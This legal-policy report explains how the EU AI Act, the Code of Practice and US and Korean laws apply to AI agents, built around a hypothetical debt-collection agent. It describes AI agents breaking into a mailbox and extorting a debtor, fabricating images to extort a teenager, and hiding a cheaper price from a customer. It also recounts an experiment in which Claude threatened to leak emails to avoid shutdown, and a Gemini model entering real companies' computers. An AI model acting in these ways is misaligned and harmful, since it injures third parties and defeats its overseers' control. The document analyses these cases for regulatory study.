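# Existing AI regulation and what law-following AI would add

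## AI agents and the ways a law can bind them

Most regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) places duties on the people and companies that develop, sell or use AI systems. AI agents fit this scheme awkwardly because they carry out tasks on a computer instead of only producing text for a human to read. They can therefore do things that would be crimes if a human did them, such as breaking into an email account. Few AI rules cover what happens when an agent does this. Some legal scholars want developers to build agents that refuse illegal acts, an idea they call law-following AI. Whether that idea adds anything depends on what the law already does and on what an agent is.

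### From text to action

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages, moving money or running code, with limited human supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, such a model can write a travel itinerary but cannot book the flight. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that this limits the harm a model can do. It may invent facts or defame someone, but a human still has to read the output and act on it.

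Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as a browser, an email account and a command line, and runs a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the current situation, and produces a next step. The scaffold carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which produces another step, until the model stops or its budget runs out. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. The comparison fits in one respect that matters a good deal for law, which is that no human has to look at anything between the instruction and the result.

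The line between agents and systems that only produce text is not perfectly sharp, since text alone can break the law, as defamation does. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*, but focus on agents because agents can take a much wider range of actions and so threaten more of what the law protects. Their definition of an agent covers only systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, and they wrote that no such system yet existed. They concede in a footnote that a less demanding definition is probably better for law and policy. That seems right, since an agent could log in to somebody else's account without permission even if it fell short of human experts at other tasks.

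The usual measure of what agents can do is the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the AI evaluation group METR, defines it as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that an agent completes with a given reliability, most often 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its own tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also from METR, reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

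A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear criteria for success, which most jobs lack. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. So the all-round expert worker that O'Keefe and colleagues define probably does not exist yet. But searching the web, logging in to a mailbox and writing an unpleasant email would take a human an afternoon at most.

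### Whom a legal rule commands

Legislators and courts address their commands to persons. O'Keefe and colleagues make the stronger claim that the modern legal system "always aims its commands at human beings". Animals act, but they cannot violate the law, and the animal trials that some premodern courts held now look bizarre. In a 2014 case about a chimpanzee, a New York appeals court observed that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for what they do.

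Companies come closest to an exception. A company is a legal person, so it owes duties in its own name and courts can fine it. But it acts through its directors and employees, and a rule changes what the company does because those people read the rule and care about the consequences. Software doesn't act through people in this way. Riedl and Desai note that human agents who misbehave can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents cannot.

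The word "agent" causes some confusion here because it already has a legal meaning. In the common law, agency arises when one person, the principal, asks another to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other agrees. An AI agent gives no such agreement. The vocabulary is still useful, and O'Keefe and colleagues use it without claiming that all of agency law applies to AI agents. In their usage, an AI agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

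A rule about AI therefore normally affects an AI system only through a person or company, and the law can address several of these. The provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A business that runs an agent to keep its own books is both deployer and principal. On a shopping platform that offers customers an agent, the platform is the deployer and the customer is the principal, and their interests can diverge. Riedl and Desai imagine a customer who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys at $450 because the platform has a deal with that seller, and the customer may never learn of the cheaper offer.

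Legislators also choose when a rule applies. An "ex ante" rule must be met before a system is released or used, just as a car model needs approval before sale. An "ex post" rule applies after a violation or harm has occurred. Examples include damages, fines and vicarious liability, which makes one party legally responsible for a wrong by another who acts for it, as employers are for employees.

An advance rule can require a provider or deployer to build in a feature or demonstrate something before the agent runs. An after-the-fact rule gives a firm that expects to pay for its agent's wrongs a reason to pick a careful agent and watch it. This incentive depends on somebody discovering the wrong, tracing it to a party, and finding a court with power over that party. Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well against agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale and whose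 decisions nobody can interpret. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent willing to break the law might have erasable memory, work across borders behind layers of software that obscure identity, and conceal its lawbreaking even from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it.

One weakness of advance rules is that someone must decide beforehand what to check. A medical device has a long but finite list of dangers, whereas a general-purpose agent can in principle break almost any law that a person with a computer can.

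### The overdue invoice

In a hypothetical case, a customer owes a firm $40,000 on an overdue invoice. The firm tells its AI agent to recover the money and gives it an email account and a browser, but says nothing about whether it may use illegal means. The agent sends reminders, which the customer ignores. It then finds the customer's password in a collection of leaked credentials, logs in to the customer's email account, reads the correspondence, and threatens to publish what it has found unless the customer pays.

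A human who did this would commit two offences: unauthorised access, for entering the mailbox, and extortion, for the threat. That the debtor really owes the money does not make this a lawful way to collect it. (Some extortion statutes give a defence to people who honestly claim what is due to them; assume that none applies.)

In a variant with one fact changed, the firm orders the threat. It tells the agent to get into the mailbox, find something embarrassing and use it.

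The variant is close to a scenario that O'Keefe and colleagues set in 2028. Criminals explicitly instruct an agent to search an online chat group for people who have made large gains in cryptocurrency, and to extort them. The agent identifies a 16-year-old behind a pseudonymous email address, fabricates compromising images of him, and demands 90 percent of his holdings within twenty-four hours. O'Keefe and colleagues class the threat as extortion under US federal law, assuming that an agent violates the law when a human who did the same things would.

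The instruction in the original invoice case looks innocent, but it causes trouble because, like every instruction, it leaves something out. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000, and asks whether the agent may use any platform or whether unstated limits apply. Agency law handles such gaps through implied authority, which is the authority an agent reasonably understands itself to have. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a person who must send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier if the principal named none. If the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spent $150, the agent may have to cover the other $50. A human debt collector told to "recover the money" fills the gap in much the same way, and also knows that burglary and blackmail can send the collector to prison. An AI agent doesn't face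 prison, so something else has to keep it within the unstated limits.

Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai expect this to make it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless goal will plan something that overtly hurts someone. But they extrapolate from models that refuse to write harmful text, and a model that declines to explain blackmail may not be as reliable forty steps into a difficult collections job. They are less hopeful about malicious users, who can obtain a model that hasn't had this training and run it on their own machines.

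Many firms probably fall somewhere between the innocent firm and the criminal one. O'Keefe and colleagues quote research by Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan on people who delegate unethical work. These people seldom tell the delegate to break a rule. They name the result they want and deliberately ignore how the delegate gets it, and they can blame the delegate if the harm is discovered. A firm that asks for its $40,000 and deliberately avoids reading the agent's log fits this description well.

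### Five questions for any legal instrument

Whether a given law binds the agent in the invoice case turns on five questions.

1. *Who has a duty to see that the agent acts lawfully?* The firm gave the instruction and stands to gain, but wrote none of the agent's software. The provider shaped how the agent behaves and has never heard of the debtor. If the firm hires the agent from a debt-collection service, that service may be the deployer, which makes three candidates. A duty to document a system, or to keep it from causing physical injury, is also a different thing from a duty to keep it within the law.

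2. *Does the duty apply before the act or only after harm?* For the debtor this is the difference between a threat that never arrives and a claim for damages. Money can compensate for some of the loss, but nobody can make private letters private again once they are out.

3. *Does the duty hold when the principal orders the illegal act or is beyond the reach of courts?* A firm that never wanted a crime has every reason to welcome an agent that stops short of one. In the variant the firm wants the threat, and a safeguard that the firm can switch off does nothing for the debtor. Fines and damages likewise mean little to a principal who is anonymous, bankrupt or abroad. Governments present a version of the same difficulty, because, as O’Keefe and colleagues note, immunity doctrines often shield the state and its officials from liability for lawless acts.

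4. *How does a court judge the act when the offence requires intent?* Most crimes have a mental-state element. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, generally requires that a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. In the original invoice case the people at the firm intended only to get paid. The threat came from a piece of software, and scholars disagree about whether software can intend anything. A prosecutor could therefore face an act that looks exactly like extortion without an obvious person, or thing, that had the guilty mind. The variant is easier on this point, since the people who gave the order plainly meant the debtor to feel threatened.

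5. *What test shows that an agent complies?* Success half the time is a reasonable way to compare agents on programming tasks and a hopeless standard for obeying the criminal law. If an agent handles ten thousand invoices a year and commits a crime over one in a thousand, that is still ten crimes. Rare failures are hard to measure. METR does not report time horizons at 99% reliability, partly because doing so would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. A test of lawfulness would run into the same difficulty, and whoever designed it would also have to settle which acts count as illegal. The leaked password is an easy call. A ninth reminder in one week, copied to the debtor's biggest customer, is a harder one.

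## Risk-based rules and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the first comprehensive law on AI, and it consists mostly of advance rules. It sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are. It imposes almost no duties for a spam filter and many for software that ranks job applicants, and it bans a few uses. This approach comes from the EU's product safety law for goods such as lifts and toys. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act also applies to providers outside Europe if they put a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output.

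The Act does not mention AI agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021, before agents built on language models were in wide use. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for companies, the Commission says that agents are not a separate category but are covered by the existing definition of an AI system. That definition includes any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce decisions or other outputs that can affect its surroundings. An agent that emails a debtor clearly meets this definition. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary", but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that an agent's legal treatment depends on who provides and deploys it, for what purpose and in which field, and not on its architecture.

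An agent is usually a general-purpose model inside a larger system. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet stresses that the Act places requirements on both. General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act and code of practice, while the Act's risk levels apply to the system.

### The four levels

| Level | What it covers | What the Act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
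| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Nine practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring | Nobody may sell or use such a system | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
| High risk (Article 6) | Certain regulated products and their safety components (Annex I); uses in eight listed areas (Annex III) | Articles 9 to 15 and a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
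| Disclosure (Article 50) | Systems that interact with people or generate content | Notice that AI is involved; marking of generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by certain older systems |
| Everything else | Spam filters, video games and most other software | Almost nothing | |

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. Most concern surveillance or scoring, such as building face-recognition databases by scraping the internet or reading employees' emotions at work. The ninth, which is new, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

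Two of the prohibitions matter more for agents. The first covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The second covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Neither the provider nor the deployer needs to have intended the harm, according to a recital to the Act (an explanatory paragraph that is not binding by itself). The European Commission singles out these two prohibitions in its answer on agents and says that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring developers to build agents that refrain from a particular kind of wrong.

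The Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases. First, the system is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as software in a surgical robot, and EU law already requires an outside body to check that product. Second, the system's intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt. Providers must still register exempt systems in an EU database, although the law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments reduced the information required.

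The disclosure rules in Article 50 are much lighter. Providers must design chatbots and agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, and deployers must label deepfakes. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*, reported that the Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply.

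### What high-risk status involves

The Act's main requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, which bind the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants.

Under Article 9 the provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when an employer uses the system as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and take measures against them. It must also test the system before sale against metrics chosen in advance. Article 10 requires the provider to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to check for bias. The provider must also write technical documentation (Article 11), build the system to keep logs automatically (Article 12) and give the employer instructions that cover what the system can and cannot do (Article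 13). Article 14 requires a design that lets a human follow what the system is doing, disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider then has to show that the system meets these requirements through a conformity assessment. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also found on toys and kettles, and registers the system. An independent body does the assessment for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside check. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents to the authorities.

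The word "appropriate" is vague, so the Act relies on technical standards to define it. If a provider follows an official European standard, its system is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on companies' quality management. The standards on how robust a system must be and how to manage its risks are still in preparation.

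Deployers have much less to do. An employer that uses the ranking system must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Gardhouse and colleagues find that only the logging and monitoring duties help with the narrower question of whether an agent performs as it should. They consider this a serious gap because the deployer decides which tools an agent gets and what it may do. In the invoice case, the firm gave the agent the email account and the browser.

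Fines under the AI Act reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3 percent for breaching most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving the authorities misleading information. Large companies face whichever figure is higher and small ones whichever is lower. Because these fines are for breaches of the Act itself, an AI agent's extortion of a debtor triggers one only if it also reveals a breach of a duty in the Act.

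National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. Agents complicate this somewhat because the company that trains a model often also sells an agent built on it. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amended Act clarifies that the Commission's AI Office supervises such combinations, except in areas including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions, which are left to national authorities.

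### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first deadline by sixteen months and the second by twelve. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new deadlines are fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the missing standards are still not ready.

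The European Parliament's researchers list those missing standards, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities, among the problems the amendment was meant to address. The missing standards are a reasonable ground for delay, because a company that had to certify a system in August 2026 would have had almost no official benchmark to use.

Critics wanted the Omnibus to do more than change the Act's dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels had only given itself more time. She argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, which is roughly the opposite of the worry that it demands too little of agents. But her criticism of the changes applies to both concerns, because the Omnibus left the structure of the high-risk rules in place and did not create a category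 for agents.

An amendment to Article 25 affects businesses that adapt general-purpose agents. If a business changes the purpose of somebody else's system so that the system becomes high-risk, the business takes over the duties of a provider. The original provider must now help by handing over documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the original provider is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use, and well-advised providers will presumably do so.

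### The invoice case in Europe

In this version of the example, the firm and its debtor are in the EU, and the firm bought an agent marketed for collecting unpaid invoices. The software company is the provider and the firm is the deployer. The example is set in early 2028 so that the Annex III rules apply.

Debt collection does not appear in Annex III. The closest entry covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, but this agent chases debts without scoring anybody. The agent is therefore not high-risk, and Articles 9 to 15 impose no obligations on the software company or the firm.

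Article 50 does apply, because the agent writes to people. The provider must design the agent so that the debtor learns that its messages come from an AI system. The debtor is probably more upset by the threat in the email than by the fact that an AI wrote it.

That leaves the prohibitions. The ban on manipulation applies only if the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and extortion works because the victim understands the situation. A debtor who pays to keep his letters private may have made a well-informed decision. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published when the first bans took effect in February 2025, place lawful persuasion outside the prohibition, but a threat to publish stolen letters is not lawful persuasion. An authority could argue that coercion counts as a manipulative technique. It could also invoke the second ban if the agent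 targeted the debtor because his finances were desperate. Neither argument requires proof of intent, so either would cover a firm that only wanted its money as well as one that ordered the threat. Both are a stretch, though, and neither addresses the break-in to the mailbox, which remains a matter for criminal law and data protection law.

The classification stays the same in the variant where the firm orders the agent to find embarrassing information and use it for blackmail. A deployer becomes a provider if it repurposes a system for a use that Article 6 treats as high-risk, and blackmail is not one of those uses. A firm that turns its invoicing agent into a tool for ranking job applicants therefore takes on the full set of provider duties, but it takes on none of them if it uses the agent for blackmail.

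### Intended purpose and general-purpose agents

A system's risk classification under the Act depends on how the provider described it. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works reasonably well for software that reads X-rays, but an agent that can operate a browser and an email account has no natural limit on its uses. The same product may sort CVs and chase invoices on the same day.

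The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because users can put them to any purpose. Under the draft, the answer depends on whether the provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses in everything it publishes.

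The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Gardhouse and colleagues still welcome them as "much-needed clarity". The guidelines close an obvious loophole, since a provider can no longer sell an agent as able to do everything and then claim that it intended no particular use.

However, these rules produce an odd result for debtors. An agent sold as an all-purpose office worker is high-risk because somebody might use it to screen job applicants, while an agent sold only for collecting debts is not, even though it will always work in situations where a threat would be effective. The provider of the all-purpose agent can also leave the high-risk category by consistently excluding recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses, but those exclusions would not make the agent less able or less likely to open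 somebody else's mailbox.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw", arguing that an agent invents routes to its goal that nobody programmed. Agents do this, but the criticism goes too far, because a provider can still state quite accurately what an agent is for. "Collecting unpaid invoices" would be true of this agent from its first polite reminder to the threat. The Act classifies the agent by its goal, but the harm in this case comes from the means it chooses.

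The same paper argues that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when companies build an agent out of several others. The division is easy to apply in the simple invoice case, but harder if the firm combines a search agent from one company with an email agent from another and adds its own software to coordinate them. The Commission's draft partly addresses this. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, the draft treats connected systems as a single system when their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and extends this to agents that coordinate linked actions. So a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a recruitment tool into harmless-looking pieces. But the linked actions must still serve one of the listed high-risk purposes.

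The Act also does not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes why this has started to matter. In September 2026, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had got into the computers of three real companies while taking a cybersecurity test. The model had searched the web and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Entering a stranger's system with a guessed password is much like entering a debtor's mailbox with a leaked one.

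A Commission spokesperson, when asked that month whether the EU needed new safeguards, replied that it already had "everything in place". The Commission was relying on the separate duties for advanced models, which it says apply from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer is still testing. The question is difficult because the Act is product legislation, designed around when a product goes on the market.

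### Must anyone test for lawbreaking?

If the invoice agent is high-risk because its provider sold it as a general office worker and excluded no uses, every duty in Articles 9 to 15 applies. But neither those articles nor the rest of the AI Act expressly requires the provider to test whether the agent will break other laws, such as the criminal code. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission notes only that high-risk systems must still comply with other applicable legislation.

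A defender of the Act can reply that it requires such a test without using the word "illegal". Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications and property. An agent that reads a debtor's letters and uses them to extract money threatens both. The risk is also foreseeable, because the AI company Anthropic has published an experiment in which it happened. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Anthropic placed its model Claude in a simulated company, with access to internal email and a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude read that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, reasoned that it could not pursue the goal while offline, and threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown.

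After that, the provider of an office agent with access to email cannot plausibly claim that it did not foresee blackmail. It would have to assess the risk, reduce it and test whether the measures work. A user ordering the agent to make a threat is arguably foreseeable misuse. Article 14 also requires that a human be able to stop the agent. Under the draft guidelines, these rules cover most agents sold for general use.

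This is a good argument, and it probably succeeds for blackmail. Article 9 would give a regulator a sound basis for requiring such a test. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, and they conclude that it deals poorly with harms nobody anticipated. But blackmail has been anticipated, and training an agent to refuse it is a design measure, which the Act ranks ahead of warnings in a manual.

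The argument is weaker for crimes that don't clearly harm particular people. If the office agent understates the firm's sales to reduce its VAT bill, the treasury loses money, but it is hard to name a person whose health, safety or fundamental rights have suffered. Breaches of export controls raise the same problem. A provider could run an exemplary Article 9 process without ever asking whether its agent would commit either offence.

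Human oversight is a weaker protection than it first appears, because the overseer works for the deployer. In the original case, somebody at the firm may notice that the agent has logged in to a stranger's mailbox and stop it, provided they are watching closely enough to catch an agent working at machine speed. But in the variant, the person who can stop the agent is the one who ordered the threat. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the broader concern that the oversight rules are a rather poor fit for a system meant to work largely without humans.

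Article 15 contributes even less. Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and many of an agent's tasks have none. Robustness is a better fit, but Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act treats it mainly as resilience to technical faults, to be addressed with backup systems and automatic shutdowns. It largely leaves out cases where a system pursues a goal by unintended means. For example, an invoice agent that always used extortion and always recovered the money would do well on consistency.

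Some scholars read the existing duties more strictly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". If authorities adopted that view, providers would have to keep many agents out of high-risk uses. The paper advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data and systems it touches, and the people it affects, and then work out which legislation each action triggers. For the invoice agent, a provider would have to list "logs in to email accounts" and consider whose accounts those might be. This would help the provider establish which rules it must follow, but it would need a separate test to find out whether the agent would refuse to open the debtor's mailbox.

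### South Korea and Colorado

Other legislatures have adopted the risk-based approach with lighter duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its equivalent of the high-risk category is "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that can significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and loan screening. Companies that offer such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, be able to explain results and keep records. They must also tell users in advance when a product uses high-impact or generative AI. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Debt collection is missing from this list too, so the invoice agent's treatment under the Korean law is much the same as under the European one,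 with far smaller penalties.

Colorado's legislature passed a narrower AI statute in 2024. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. In 2025, before the statute took effect, the state delayed its start from February to June 2026. Unlike most of the European duties, the duty of care in the 2024 text referred directly to conduct that other laws forbid. But it covered only unlawful discrimination, so an AI agent that blackmailed debtors without discriminating among them would not have breached it.

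## Disclosure and safety rules for frontier developers

Risk-based laws regulate AI systems according to their intended use, so they may not cover an agent built to collect debts. Legislators have also adopted rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These rules apply to the companies that train the models, regardless of how customers later use them.

The EU, California and New York have similar rules for frontier developers. The rules apply only to developers above a threshold, usually an amount of computing power, which only a handful meet. Each of these developers must write a safety framework explaining how it tests for a short list of severe risks and what it does about them. It must also report serious incidents to a public authority by a deadline, and employees who raise concerns have some protection. The main aim is to get information from the companies.

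| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
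| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, require access to a model or order a recall until a year after these duties began.

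The details are in the European AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. A provider that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Before release, a signatory identifies the systemic risks its model poses and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result, with a safety margin, against criteria it wrote itself. If the risk is unacceptable, it must either hold the model back or add safeguards and assess it again. It also sends the AI Office a report containing its test results and its reasons for going ahead, but it does not need the Office's approval at any point. The public gets a summary at most,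 and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health or property, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The code's provision for whistleblowers is weaker, since it lists freedom from retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture, though a separate EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law.

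### What the code requires about "lawlessness"

The final version of the code, like an earlier draft, lists "lawlessness" among the model propensities that providers should consider. The European AI Office defines it as acting "without reasonable regard to legal duties" that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected.

This is very close to the idea of law-following AI. It covers legal duties in general, not only criminal ones, and it avoids the question of whether software can have legal duties by referring to the duties a person in the same position would have. "Reasonable regard" is a weaker standard than obedience, but a model that met it would not, for example, open a stranger's mailbox to collect a debt.

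The code does much less with the definition than its wording suggests. Lawlessness appears in an appendix of "potential systemic risk sources", next to discriminatory bias and a tendency to hallucinate. A provider must consider these sources when identifying the systemic risks its model poses. The provider's list of risks must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The code treats lawlessness as a possible cause of these four risks, or of others the provider identifies, rather than as a fifth risk.

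For each systemic risk it identifies, the provider must evaluate the model's relevant capabilities and propensities. It has to examine a model's disregard for law only if it concludes that this could contribute to a systemic risk, such as loss of control. Otherwise, it need not test whether the model obeys the law. The provider would have to describe how it identified the risks, so the AI Office could object. But the code sets no minimum standard for lawfulness and names no laws that the model must follow. A provider may release a model with a known tendency to disregard the law if it judges the resulting systemic risks acceptable.

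A stricter reading is possible. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and the code gives privacy and economic security as examples of what may be at stake. A frontier model can run inside the agents of thousands of firms. If it tends to break into mailboxes whenever that helps, each break-in is small, but together they may be a systemic risk to privacy. The code tells signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which favours this reading. But the provider would still have to accept that the risk is specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, and it could argue that much weaker software can use a leaked password.

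Another provision, which may turn out to be more useful, requires the report to the AI Office to specify how the provider intends the model to behave, including its principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. The AI Office can therefore see whether the provider wants its model to refuse illegal orders, but the code does not require the provider's policy to be a good one.

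### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or sufficiently (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

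SB 53 sets two levels of duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If such a company and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

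The larger companies must also comply with their own frameworks, so the commitments in them are legally binding. If a company breaks one, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and a negligible share for the largest. A company can also change its commitments, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers are not required to have a framework, and the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

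The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the statute, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The rules would not protect an engineer on a billing product who notices that AI agents are threatening debtors, though California's general whistleblower law might still help.

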